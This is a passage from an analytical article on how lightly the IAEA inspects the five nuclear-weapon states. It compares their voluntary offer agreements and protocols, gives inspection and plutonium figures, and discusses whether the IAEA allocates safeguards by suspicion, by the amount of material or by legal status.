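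The Dutch could close their plant too, but the uranium would remain under safeguards wherever it went next. The narrow exception for uses such as submarine fuel would not cover weapons. To make uranium for weapons lawfully, the Netherlands would first have to withdraw from the NPT, which requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify withdrawal. The notice period would give other governments time to react, which they might not have with Portsmouth.

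### How the five agreements differ

The other four nuclear-weapon states have the same basic arrangement but promise different amounts. The table shows the agreements now in force, including the Soviet one, which Russia took over.

| Country | What it offers | Grounds for leaving something out | Right of withdrawal | Reports on listed plants that the IAEA has not selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Material in all facilities outside the exclusion | Direct national security significance | By advance notice, without giving a reason; it can remove a facility without advance notice in exceptional circumstances | Only from plants chosen for reporting |
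| United Kingdom | Material in all facilities outside the exclusion | National security only | By advance notice, for national security reasons only | Yes |
| France | Material that France designates, in facilities it lists | None needed | By advance notice, without giving a reason | Yes |
| Russia | Peaceful facilities that Russia designates | None needed | By notice, in advance except in exceptional circumstances, without giving a reason | No |
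| China | Peaceful facilities that China designates | None needed | By notice, in advance except in exceptional circumstances, without giving a reason | No |

Britain has accepted the tightest terms. Under the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), it may remove a facility from its list or withdraw material only for national security reasons. It probably wouldn't have to prove those reasons, since that would be hard to do without revealing what it wanted to protect. But it would break the agreement if it withdrew civil plutonium because inspections were expensive. France could do that without breaking its own agreement, because the IAEA's *Accord entre la France, la Communauté Européenne de l'Energie Atomique* (1981) allows it to take facilities off its list at any time, as long as it gives notice.

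The Soviet offer openly covered only some facilities, and the preamble to *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (IAEA, 1985) calls it an act of good will. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes China's 1985 offer more broadly, as covering its civilian nuclear facilities. But the preamble to the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989) refers only to certain civil installations, and safeguards apply only at those that China designates. So if a Chinese or Russian civil reactor is missing from its country's list, that is not evidence that the government is hiding something there or has broken a promise.

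Britain and France send the IAEA accounts for everything on their lists, whether or not inspectors visit. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, also supplies basic design information for every facility offered. The accounts give the IAEA a running record of the civil material on the British and French lists, which it can compare with other countries' reports of their shipments. The agreements with Russia and China give it such accounts only for selected plants.

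China's agreement is also looser about procedures. The American and Soviet agreements commit the IAEA to the same procedures it follows at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states, while China's refers only to the procedures in the agreement itself. I doubt this changes much day to day, because those procedures closely resemble the standard ones, but China's inspections would not automatically change if the IAEA tightened its practice elsewhere.

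The American agreement protects the state most if something goes wrong. Under the other four agreements, the Board can demand a remedy when the IAEA cannot verify that material has stayed where it should. Under the American one, the Board must first find non-compliance. If the records at a British plant were too confused for inspectors to reach a conclusion, the Board could act on that uncertainty alone, but at an American plant it would have to decide that the confusion was itself a breach.

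### Euratom and Britain's departure from it

Euratom also inspects France's civil nuclear plants. European law requires it to check that civil nuclear material isn't diverted from its intended use. Operators must declare their plants' main technical features and keep records, and Euratom can send inspectors and impose penalties. These checks apply even to civil plants that France leaves off the list it gives the IAEA.

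Euratom is also a party to the French agreement. It supplies the accounting reports and design information, and the IAEA checks Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. The IAEA must make full use of Euratom's system and avoid repeating its work. France must tell both organisations before it withdraws anything, and France and Euratom must approve the IAEA's inspectors.

Euratom therefore inspects French civil plants that the IAEA has not selected. However, its checks don't prevent material from going to military use, since the Euratom treaty exempts material intended for defence. They may also do less to reassure countries outside Europe, which have no part in running Euratom.

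Including Euratom as a third party made the arrangements slower to set up. Britain was the first nuclear-weapon state to conclude a voluntary offer agreement, which took effect on 14 August 1978, according to *BREXATOM* (2019). European officials were still seeking approval for the detailed rules more than fourteen months later, according to the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements" Supplementing the Agreement* (1979).

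Britain had to replace this agreement because it had decided to leave the European Union and Euratom. It signed a new one with the IAEA alone in June 2018, a day after the Board approved it. The new agreement took effect at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2020, the moment the old one ended.

The IAEA's rights stayed broadly the same. It still selects facilities from a list, and Britain may still exclude things only for national security reasons. But Britain now runs its own accounting and control system, and ONR sends the reports that used to come through Euratom. British officials told the IAEA's General Conference in 2017 that the domestic system would meet Euratom's standards, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace, a Japanese disarmament site. Even so, a plant that the IAEA doesn't select now has only British inspectors instead of European ones.

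Britain also had commercial reasons to avoid a gap in safeguards. A nuclear cooperation agreement between Britain and the United States, published by the UK government (2018), notes Britain's clear commitment to conclude new safeguards arrangements with the IAEA. Foreign suppliers generally want assurance that their nuclear goods will stay in peaceful use, and a country without safeguards may find it harder to buy them. A nuclear-weapon state therefore has a practical reason to keep a safeguards agreement that the NPT does not require.

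### The additional protocols

All five states have also signed additional protocols, choosing which parts of the model text to accept. One of the most intrusive parts is complementary access, which lets IAEA inspectors visit a site, usually with 24 hours' notice. They use it to check for undeclared nuclear material or activities, or to settle a question about the state's declarations.

Searching a nuclear-weapon state for undeclared material would make little sense, because the state may lawfully have plenty of it. The British, French, Russian and Chinese protocols therefore concentrate on dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. If a French company exports specialised enrichment equipment to Brazil, for example, France reports the sale. The report is useful mainly because it lets the IAEA check whether Brazil has declared the equipment.

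The protocols differ most over access. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, the American, British and French protocols provide for complementary access, while the Russian and Chinese ones do not. It reported around 2018 that only the United States had hosted such a visit. Britain has since replaced its protocol because Euratom was a party to the old one. It signed the new one, *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), on the same day as its new safeguards agreement.

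The United States went furthest towards the model text. Its protocol, signed in June 1998 and in force since January 2009, accepts all the standard measures but adds a national security exclusion. Article 1 exempts the United States from applying any measure that would give the IAEA access to activities with direct national security significance, or to places and information associated with them. The US government treats what the exclusion covers as its own decision.

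This exclusion is broader than the similar one in the 1977 agreement, which keeps whole facilities off a list. The protocol's exclusion can apply to a single room or document at a site that is otherwise open. For instance, a university might declare its research on reactor fuel but close one laboratory to inspectors because that lab does related work for the navy.

Non-nuclear-weapon states can also protect secrets under the model text, but only through a weaker measure called managed access. A Japanese company could cover a machine or turn off a screen before inspectors came in, to protect its trade secrets. It would still have to let them do enough to establish that the site had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The United States can also use managed access at sensitive sites, or refuse entry altogether.

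There is a good argument for some exclusion. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, and the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire weapons. Showing a foreign inspector how an American warhead works could contribute to proliferation. But this argument justifies excluding only weapons designs and the places that would reveal them. "Direct national security significance" could cover much more, including ordinary fuel for naval reactors, and no outside body checks whether the United States applies the phrase narrowly.

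## How much inspection do the nuclear-weapon states receive?

The nuclear-weapon states receive very little inspection. In 2018 the IAEA spent 397 person-days inspecting plants in all five states combined. The standard formula would allow 420 person-days at a single enrichment plant making 500 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent a year.

The five differ a great deal, though. Inspectors went to Britain 39 times in 2018 and to Russia once.

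These figures come from *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019), a restricted document that a law blog later posted online. The IAEA sends its Board such a report every year and asks permission to release only the conclusions and some background, as it did in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020). Australia was still asking for that release in June 2026, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. Although the IAEA publishes a yearly list of the facilities under safeguards, it does not publish how many inspections it carries out in the nuclear-weapon states, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024).

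### Which plants do inspectors visit?

In 2018 the five states had 417 facilities on their lists. The IAEA had selected 11 of them, or parts of them, and inspected nine. The number under safeguards was ten by 2022 and still ten in 2024, according to a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

| Country | Facilities offered, 2018 | Selected, 2018 | Inspections, 2018 | Person-days of inspection, 2018 | Cost to the IAEA's regular budget, 2018 | Facilities under safeguards, 2022 |
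|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 39 | 188 | €2.1 million | An enrichment plant and two stores |
| France | 17 | 3 | 19 | 123 | €1.5 million | A fuel factory, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant |
| China | 25 | 3 | 7 | 61 | €0.9 million | A power reactor and an enrichment plant |
| United States | 292 | 1 | 4 | 19 | None | A store |
| Russia | 22 | 1 | 1 | 6 | None | A store |

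Ranking the five by the share of listed plants that the IAEA selects would be misleading, because the share depends on how many plants each state lists. The American list is long partly because it includes power reactors that have shut down, as the opening pages of the NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018) show. France had 58 working power reactors but offered only 17 facilities of all kinds, so its share is high mainly because its list is short.

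Three enrichment plants, in Britain, France and China, accounted for 290 of the 397 person-days of inspection. The French reprocessing plant had one inspection, which took 12 person-days. The one power reactor on the list had no inspections that year, only two visits to check its design. It was the only one of the 257 power reactors under IAEA safeguards that was in the five nuclear-weapon states, which run more than half of the world's reactors.

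This pattern fits the IAEA's criteria for selecting plants in these states. The agency considers whether a visit would meet an obligation under another agreement, teach inspectors something useful, or make it cheaper to check exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Enrichment plants do well on the last two criteria because the technology is difficult to inspect and their customers include foreign power companies. Under these criteria, the IAEA would not choose a site simply because it held the largest stock of plutonium.

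The IAEA also made two visits to France in 2018 under its additional protocol. It made none to the other four.

### Effort and cost

The IAEA carried out 3,011 inspections, design checks and short-notice visits worldwide in 2018. Only 84 of these, or just under 3 percent, were in the five nuclear-weapon states. These states accounted for 5.5 percent of the days spent in the field, including travel and rest days (747.5 of about 13,600).

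Inspectors spent between about 715 and 800 days a year in the five nuclear-weapon states from 2014 to 2018, with no clear trend. The worldwide workload has since grown a little. Nuclear Engineering International reports more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, and the IAEA counted over 3,150 field activities at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations in 2024. If the five still account for about 750 days a year, their share is now around 5 percent, but there is no published figure to check this against.

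In 2018 the IAEA spent €4.6 million of its regular budget on inspecting the five nuclear-weapon states, or 4 percent of the spending that it could assign to particular states. It spent €18.6 million on Japan, four times as much as on all five. It spent €3.1 million on the Netherlands, with one enrichment plant and one power reactor, which was more than it spent on any nuclear-weapon state. It also spent more on Lithuania, which closed its last power reactor in 2009, than on France.

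The €4.6 million excludes inspections in the United States and Russia, which voluntary contributions paid for. Those inspections can't have cost much, since inspectors spent 33 days in the field in the United States and 14 in Russia. But the arrangement weakens the argument that the IAEA can't afford to inspect nuclear-weapon states, because the agency already has a way to fund such inspections without taking money from inspections elsewhere.

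### A small effort that covers a lot of plutonium

The five nuclear-weapon states' share of the nuclear material under IAEA safeguards is quite different from their share of inspections. At the end of 2018, they had about a sixth of that material, measured in significant quantities.

| Kind of agreement | Significant quantities under safeguards, end of 2018 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 173,438 | 81.5% |
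| Voluntary offer | 35,139 | 16.5% |
| Item-specific | 4,237 | 2.0% |
| Total | 212,814 | 100% |

More than half of the material under voluntary offer agreements was plutonium in spent fuel or reactor cores, where it is hard to steal or use. But another 10,917 significant quantities, or about 87 tonnes, were plutonium outside spent fuel and reactor cores. This was 90 percent of all such plutonium under IAEA safeguards worldwide. None of the five nuclear-weapon states had any highly enriched uranium under safeguards.

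Seventeen percent of the material needs only 5.5 percent of the field effort, partly because large stores take little work to inspect. If 1,000 sealed containers of plutonium sit untouched in one building, inspectors can check the seals and the camera recordings and measure a small sample. The same plutonium would take far more work to inspect if it were moving through a fuel factory. A low number of inspection days therefore doesn't prove that the inspections are poor, though it does mean that inspectors see very few of the places where civil material is in use.

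### The United States since 1981

Inspection in the United States has declined a great deal. From 1981 until 1988, inspectors rotated among commercial fuel factories and power reactors. Few companies had inspectors for long, but any company with a reactor or a fuel factory could reasonably expect to be inspected at some point.

The unannounced visits to the Portsmouth enrichment plant were more demanding. Between scheduled visits, the operator of a centrifuge plant could reconnect the pipes, make some highly enriched uranium, and put everything back. Unannounced visits make this much riskier for the operator.

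The IAEA has inspected about 20 American facilities since 1980, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a page by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC. Twelve of them held NRC licences. Over the same period, the NRC has put more than 250 licensed facilities on the list of those eligible for inspection. Another NRC page says the IAEA inspected thirteen licensed facilities, made up of six power reactors, five fuel factories and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium. The NRC last reviewed both pages in December 2020. On either count, the IAEA has inspected about one in twenty of the licensed facilities.

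By 2020 only one American facility was still under inspection, a plutonium vault called K-Area at the Department of Energy's Savannah River site in South Carolina. The American entry for 2022 is also a single store, which contains plutonium that the United States has declared excess to its defence needs.

Four commercial plants in the United States send the IAEA accounts of their nuclear material but have no routine inspections. Three make fuel, in Washington State, South Carolina and North Carolina. The fourth is an enrichment plant in New Mexico that belongs to Urenco, a European company. Urenco also enriches uranium in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, where inspectors visit its centrifuge halls.

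President Johnson made the American offer in 1967 to prevent this kind of difference. For roughly the first eight years the rotation did so to a modest extent, but by 2020 the IAEA was not routinely inspecting any commercial plant in the United States. The allies don't seem to mind much, perhaps because inspections turned out to be less burdensome than they had expected.

### Where the weapon-usable material is

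The lists of eligible plants cover civil industry, but militaries hold most of the world's highly enriched uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates global stocks of fissile material each year. According to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025.

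Non-nuclear-weapon states held about 4 tonnes of the uranium. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea probably have little more than ten tonnes between them, so the five nuclear-weapon states hold about 99 percent. Russia has roughly half of the world total, and the United States has most of the rest. About 1,100 tonnes are in weapons or available for them. Much of the remainder is set aside for naval and research reactors, or is material that the United States plans to dilute.

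Plutonium is more evenly spread, and most of it isn't in military stocks. Decades of civil reprocessing have left Britain and France with more of it than the United States has.

| Owner | In weapons or available for them (tonnes) | Not available for weapons (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 88 | 106 | 194 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | 116.8 | 120 |
| France | 6 | 99.5 | 105.5 |
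| United States | 38.4 | 49.4 | 87.8 |
| China | 3 | 0.04 (declared for 2016) | 3 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | Less than 1 each | 10 (all Indian) | About 12 |
| Non-nuclear-weapon states | 0 | 47 | 47 |
| World | 140 | 430 | 570 |

IPFM gives Russia's figure in the second column as 116.1 tonnes, but it should be 106.1, which is the sum of the amounts IPFM lists and fits the world total much better.

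The five therefore own about 510 tonnes, or 90 percent of the world's separated plutonium, and have about 96 percent on their territory. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes but keeps only 8.6 at home, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The rest is in Britain and France, where Japanese power companies sent their spent fuel for reprocessing.

"Not available for weapons" usually means only that a government has declared the plutonium civil or promised not to use it in weapons. The Russian figure includes 25 tonnes that Russia pledged under an agreement with the United States, which Russia formally left in October 2025. The plutonium may well be where it was, but Russia is no longer bound by that treaty promise.

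### How much of it does the IAEA check?

About 0.3 percent of the nuclear-weapon states' highly enriched uranium is under international inspection. The IAEA safeguards the 4 tonnes in non-nuclear-weapon states, and Euratom safeguards another 3.8 tonnes that France has declared civil. The remaining global stock, including about half a tonne that Britain describes as civilian, has no international inspection.

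Estimates of how much plutonium is under IAEA safeguards differ. IPFM counts about 50 tonnes, or 9 percent of the world total. Nearly all of it belongs to non-nuclear-weapon states, but 3 tonnes are from the United States and a little is from India. The IAEA's figure for the end of 2018 was 12,079 significant quantities, or about 97 tonnes, which would be 17 percent of the current world stock.

The IPFM and IAEA figures seem to differ mainly because IPFM treats all of Britain's own civil plutonium as outside international safeguards, although two British stores were on the IAEA's list in 2022. IPFM also places France's plutonium under Euratom only, even though the IAEA has selected a French reprocessing plant. The IAEA's figure is older but probably the better guide, because the IAEA knows what it is safeguarding. Even so, at least four-fifths of the world's separated plutonium is outside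 IAEA safeguards.

Military secrecy explains only part of this. At the end of 2024, governments had declared about 379 tonnes of plutonium to be civilian, and by IPFM's count 232 tonnes of it had neither IAEA nor Euratom safeguards. Even if we accept the IAEA's higher figure and subtract 50 tonnes for British plutonium that inspectors do check, about 180 tonnes would remain, or more than 22,000 significant quantities, in stocks that the owners say they will never use for weapons.

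### China's fast reactors

This gap could matter most in China over the next few years. China has built a large fast reactor at Xiapu, on the Fujian coast, and has been building a second one next to it. It has also been building plants in Gansu province to reprocess spent fuel. The Chinese government describes all of these facilities as civil, and they would let it get much more energy out of each tonne of uranium.

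Fast reactors could also produce excellent weapons material. Their operators can surround the core with a blanket of uranium-238, the common isotope that ordinary reactors mostly leave unused. Neutrons escaping from the core turn some of the blanket into plutonium. If the operators remove the blanket fairly soon, nearly all of that plutonium is plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers prefer. A reprocessing plant can then separate it. A reactor that made 160 kg a year this way would produce 20 significant quantities annually while also supplying electricity to the grid.

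American defence officials have warned for several years that China may use these plants to enlarge its arsenal. There is some reason for concern, because China's military plutonium stock of about 3 tonnes is small compared with Russia's or America's, and it would need more to build an arsenal of similar size. China also stopped reporting its civil plutonium after 2016, when it declared only 40.9 kg, so other governments have no official figure for how much it has separated since.

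But none of this shows that China has diverted anything. Russia and India also have fast reactors, and civil planners have wanted them since the 1950s. IPFM does not list China as still producing material for weapons.

Inspectors could help settle the matter, but only if China offered the plants and the IAEA selected them. No Chinese reprocessing plant was on the list for 2022. Even with inspectors present, China could lawfully withdraw the plutonium for weapons by giving notice. If the IAEA told its Board, other countries would at least learn that the plutonium had left safeguards. At present they have to rely on satellite pictures, intelligence and China's own statements.

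### What the yearly conclusion means

Every year the IAEA issues a one-sentence conclusion about the five nuclear-weapon states. For 2024, as for 2018 and 2019, it found that the nuclear material it safeguarded at selected plants had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from safeguards by the agreed procedure.

At the selected plants, inspectors have compared the accounts with the material and found no sign that any of it went missing without notice, so the IAEA's conclusion about those plants is a real finding. If 20 kg of plutonium disappeared from the American vault and nobody could explain it, the IAEA should not be able to repeat that conclusion.

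The conclusion would stay the same if China moved a tonne of plutonium from an unselected reprocessing plant to a weapons factory, or if the United States gave notice and took all the plutonium in the Savannah River vault for new warheads. It therefore does not show that the five states' civil nuclear industries are peaceful.

The "or" in that sentence also leaves unclear which of the two things happened. The IAEA partly answers this by naming the states where nothing was withdrawn. In 2018 these were France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which suggests that China did withdraw something. For 2022 the IAEA named only France, Russia and the United Kingdom, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace, so both China and the United States probably withdrew material. The public statements don't give the amounts or destinations. The material may simply have been reactor fuel moved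 to a plant outside the list.

Britain is more open about withdrawing material from safeguards. Since a 1998 defence review, its governments have promised to withdraw only small quantities of material that is unsuitable for nuclear explosives, and to make the details public. ONR, the British regulator, publishes the withdrawals. They can come from any plant that Britain has offered, while the IAEA's statement covers only selected plants, so ONR can correctly report a withdrawal in a year when the IAEA correctly reports none.

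Publishing a list of withdrawals, as Britain does, takes very little effort and resolves the question that the IAEA's sentence leaves open. The other four nuclear-weapon states could do the same without changing their agreements or admitting more inspectors. The United States and France might object that such a list could reveal something about their military programmes. That would justify leaving out some details, but would hardly justify publishing nothing about withdrawals that have no military purpose.

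### Is "token" a fair word?

Critics often call inspection in the nuclear-weapon states token, meaning it exists mainly so governments can say they accept it. This description is clearly fair for Russia. Inspectors made one visit in 2018, spending six person-days at a store in Angarsk, Siberia, that holds low-enriched uranium in reserve for countries that lose their usual supplier. Russia reported no changes to the store's inventory that year. Russia owns more separated plutonium than any other country, and IPFM lists none of it as being under IAEA safeguards.

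"Barely inspected" is a fair description of the United States too, at least since the rotation ended. The United States offers nearly 300 facilities, and the IAEA inspects one of them. The 3 tonnes of plutonium under safeguards are about 3 percent of what the country owns. The IAEA shares the blame in this case, because the United States has offered far more than the agency has chosen to inspect. The IAEA could select the Urenco plant in New Mexico for full inspection at any time.

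China is harder to judge. Its enrichment plant is inspected regularly, which took up nearly all of the 61 person-days that inspectors worked in China in 2018. This is serious work at a sensitive plant, but other countries are worried about the plutonium that China may be separating, and they learn nothing about that from these inspections. Saying that China is "barely" inspected is therefore a little unfair to the inspectors, though it is about right for China's offer as a whole.

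I don't think "barely inspected" is a fair description of France, mainly because Euratom can inspect all French civil material. If the IAEA were the only inspectorate, a single inspection of the reprocessing plant in a year would look like very little for a country with more than 100 tonnes of plutonium.

Of the five nuclear-weapon states, Britain fits the description "barely inspected" least. More than half of the inspections in the five states in 2018 took place there, covering an enrichment plant and two stores. Because Britain reports on every plant it offers, it also sent about 380,000 of the 877,000 inventory changes reported to the IAEA worldwide that year. But inspectors visited only three of its 61 listed facilities, so for the other 58 the IAEA had Britain's figures and no measurements of its own.

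## Do safeguards follow suspicion, material or legal status?

A country's legal status determines whether it has to accept inspection at all. How much inspection it gets depends mostly on its nuclear material, though suspicion adds to it in a few places, most obviously Iran. The common explanation for the light inspection of the nuclear-weapon states, that safeguards are meant for countries that might secretly want a bomb, is therefore only partly true.

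### Switzerland, Israel and the Holy See

Switzerland and Iran have both promised to put all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, and the IAEA must apply them in both countries, even though nobody expects Switzerland to build a bomb.

In 2018 inspectors worked 107 person-days in Switzerland and four in Israel, according to the IAEA's figures. Most experts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, but it never joined the NPT, so inspectors see only the items that its older agreement specifies. North Korea has openly tested nuclear weapons but had no inspections that year. The IAEA still spent about €1.5 million on the country, partly to stay ready to return.

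The Holy See has no nuclear facilities, yet it sent the IAEA 14 declarations under its additional protocol in 2018, while Russia sent ten. The Holy See's declarations were presumably short, but it had accepted the whole protocol, whereas Russia had chosen which parts to accept. Suspicion is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for inspection.

### The ceilings on routine inspection

The original design tied the amount of inspection to the material in each plant. Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153, the model comprehensive agreement, limits routine inspections at each plant each year, based on the effective kilograms of material there.

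One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to 1 percent or more counts as its weight times the square of its enrichment, so a kilogram at 90 percent is 0.81 effective kilograms and a kilogram at 4 percent is 0.0016. The multiplier is 0.0001 for natural uranium and 0.00005 for thorium and the most depleted uranium. At these rates, 4,000 tonnes of natural uranium count the same as 400 kg of plutonium.

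In the table, E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger.

| Kind of facility | Maximum routine inspection per year (person-days) | Maximum if E is 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 | 50 |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is more | 600 |
| Any other plant | 100 + (0.4 × E) | 260 |

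These limits apply to facilities with more than five effective kilograms. Smaller ones get at most one routine inspection a year.

Take a Japanese factory that makes reactor fuel from plutonium and has 400 kg of it, or 50 significant quantities. If no more than that passes through in a year, the calculation is:

30 × √400 = 30 × 20 = 600 person-days

The model text counts 300 days of inspection as a year's work for one inspector, so the IAEA could keep two inspectors at the factory all year. If the factory had four times as much plutonium, the maximum would only double, to 1,200 person-days. This makes some sense, because inspectors measure a random sample, which doesn't need to grow in proportion to the stock. If the company moved the 400 kg into a sealed store, the maximum there would be 50 person-days.

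If the same factory were in Russia or China and the IAEA had not selected it, the formula would still give 600 person-days. That figure would have no effect, because it limits how far the IAEA can use its right to inspect, and the agency has no such right at an unselected plant. The plant would receive no routine inspections, whether it had 400 kg of plutonium or 40 tonnes.

Even in Japan, the IAEA does not aim to carry out the maximum amount of inspection. Under the text that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, the IAEA decides how much routine inspection it needs by considering the form of the material, the quality of the country's accounts, how promptly its reports arrive, and how closely its plants are linked with plants abroad. The criteria do not include a country's alliances, form of government or suspected ambitions.

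The model text does let the IAEA act on suspicion in one way. If the IAEA finds a government's information, including its explanations, inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may exceed the routine limits or go to other places. It must consult the government first and needs the government's agreement to visit extra places, although the IAEA's Board can demand action it considers essential and urgent. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the IAEA has hardly used the procedure since.

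### Which countries take the most effort?

Japan, Iran, Canada and Germany accounted for just over half of the roughly 6,700 person-days that inspectors worked worldwide in 2018.

| Country | Facilities under safeguards | Person-days of inspection | Person-days per facility | Cost to the IAEA's regular budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 125 | 1,375 | 11 | €18.6 million |
| Iran | 21 | 989 | 47 | €17.0 million |
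| Canada | 34 | 837 | 25 | €12.4 million |
| Germany | 67 | 346 | 5 | €6.8 million |
| India | 13 | 268 | 21 | €3.0 million |
| South Korea | 46 | 230 | 5 | €4.9 million |
| Five nuclear-weapon states together | 11 | 397 | 36 | €4.6 million |

Canada's place near the top mainly reflects how its reactors are refuelled, more than any suspicion. Most power reactors shut down every year or two to refuel, and inspectors can check the fuel then. Canadian operators replace fuel while the reactor is running, so used fuel comes out all the time and inspectors have more to track.

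Japan has a very large nuclear industry, including a commercial reprocessing plant at Rokkasho that could separate tonnes of plutonium a year. The plant was shut down in 2018, but the IAEA still ran its own laboratory on the site and analysed 87 samples there.

The pattern extends beyond these two countries. In *Analysis of the IAEA's Approach to Allocation of Safeguards Resources*, Robertson (2016) analyzed data for 2013 and 2014 and found that the size of each country's safeguarded nuclear industry explained much of the variation in cost and person-days. The relationship was nearly linear, which surprised Robertson, because a country with twice as many reactors doesn't have twice as many ways to get material for a bomb.

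Iran is the clearest exception to the general pattern that inspection effort follows the amount of nuclear material. In 2018 the IAEA placed Iran in a group of 59 countries that together had about half a percent of the world's safeguarded material, measured in significant quantities. Iran alone accounted for nearly 15 percent of the inspection person-days.

The type of plant doesn't fully explain this either. Iran's three enrichment plants took about 200 person-days each. Five enrichment plants in countries where the IAEA was satisfied that all material was in peaceful use averaged 67, although the German and Dutch plants among them are much larger than Iran's.

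Suspicion was the underlying reason, but it led to closer inspection mainly through an agreement. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and much closer monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA attributed 1,187 days in the field in 2018 to the deal, and spent €5.1 million of voluntary contributions on that work in addition to the €17 million in the table.

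Suspicion can also end with less inspection. By early September 2025, after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites that June, the IAEA (2025) had received no accounting reports on any Iranian facility and had visited only the Bushehr power station. Iran later let inspectors into undamaged facilities, but in March 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its Board that it still had neither the required reports on the damaged facilities nor access to them. By then all fieldwork in Iran had stopped. In mid-2026, therefore, inspectors were working in neither Iran nor North Korea, the two countries whose programmes worried many governments most.

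### How the IAEA judges a country as a whole

Counting declared material did not reveal Iraq's secret weapons programme, although part of it was near safeguarded research sites, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress. The year after the Iraqi programme came to light, the IAEA discovered that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced.

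The IAEA now looks at all the evidence about a country together, in a process it calls state evaluation. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides the evidence into what the government reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including news, scientific papers, company announcements, and information that governments volunteer about one another. Software gathers published material twice a day, and analysts who each follow a set of countries check the results.

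Much of these sources' value comes from comparing them. Suppose a government declares that it has no enrichment programme, but its engineers publish a paper on very fast rotors, another government reports selling it special steel, and an inspector wipes a laboratory bench with a cloth and finds a speck of enriched uranium. Each could have an innocent explanation. The rotors might be for a pump, and the speck might have arrived on second-hand equipment. Together, they are a good reason to ask the government questions and visit the laboratory again.

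The IAEA must resolve every anomaly and inconsistency it has found before it can reach the broader conclusion that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. In 2018 it had not reached this conclusion for Iran.

A favourable conclusion usually means fewer routine inspections. In 2018 the IAEA spent about 5 person-days on each power reactor in countries where it had reached the broader conclusion and adjusted its inspections to match, compared with about 13 in countries with a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol. Some of this gap may reflect reactor design rather than trust, because the countries without a protocol included Argentina, whose reactors refuel while running. However, Canada's reactors do too, and they are included in the lower average.

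Countries can also recover from suspicion. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium without declaring it. By 2018 the IAEA had reached the broader conclusion for South Korea and was spending about as much inspection time per facility there as in Germany.

### The state-level concept

The IAEA traditionally applied much the same checks at every facility of a given type. Under the state-level concept, it works out how a particular country could get material for a weapon and plans its inspections to cover those routes. By the end of 2018 it had made such plans for 130 countries with comprehensive agreements, and in 2024 it finished revising the procedure for countries with the broader conclusion.

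A group of IAEA staff starts the planning by listing the possible routes, or acquisition paths. A government might take plutonium from a declared store and turn it into metal in a secret workshop, or build a secret enrichment plant from scratch. The group estimates how long each route would take, using standard times for a model secret facility. It then sorts the routes by time: two years or less, two to five years, or longer.

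Quick routes get a higher detection target, especially if they involve the most sensitive materials and plants. The group chooses the inspections and office research needed to meet the targets, and tries to cover several with a single visit.

So even a trusted country can need a lot of inspection. Japan already has separated plutonium, so its quickest route to a bomb is short even if its government has no interest in one. A country with one small research reactor would normally have much more to build first.

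Besides a country's capability, the IAEA considers its safeguards agreement and the kind of conclusion the agency has drawn about it. Unresolved questions can therefore lead to different amounts of inspection in countries with similar plants.

The revised procedure has barely changed the number of visits. Almost every country could expect the same number as before or fewer, and a few could expect slightly more. By mid-2025 the IAEA had used it for 45 countries, all of which already had the broader conclusion, so the IAEA applied it first to the least suspected countries. The IAEA plans to adapt it for other countries with comprehensive agreements before considering whether to use it in the nuclear-weapon states.

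### Does this let politics in?

Russia began objecting to the state-level concept around 2012, and several other governments, including Iran's, raised similar concerns. They mainly argued that uniform rules protect countries from political judgement, because two countries with the same kind of reactor get the same inspections. If the IAEA can consider factors specific to each country, they said, its staff could go easy on an American ally and be strict with an American rival, and the difference in treatment would be hard to prove.

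The objectors also distrusted information that governments supply about one another. An intelligence agency can choose what to pass on, and the accused government may never see the original evidence. Some complained that the IAEA's staff had developed the concept without giving member states enough say.

The Director General responded with a detailed explanation in 2014, and the General Conference of all member states later welcomed the clarifications. The IAEA maintains that the approach gives it no new rights and lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". It also points out that, under the 1972 model text, it was already supposed to concentrate on material that could readily be used in weapons.

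The revisions finished in 2024 make this reply more convincing. Staff now use common standards to estimate how long a route would take and to decide how much effort to put into detecting it. Experts from thirteen countries, including Russia, helped set the standard times.

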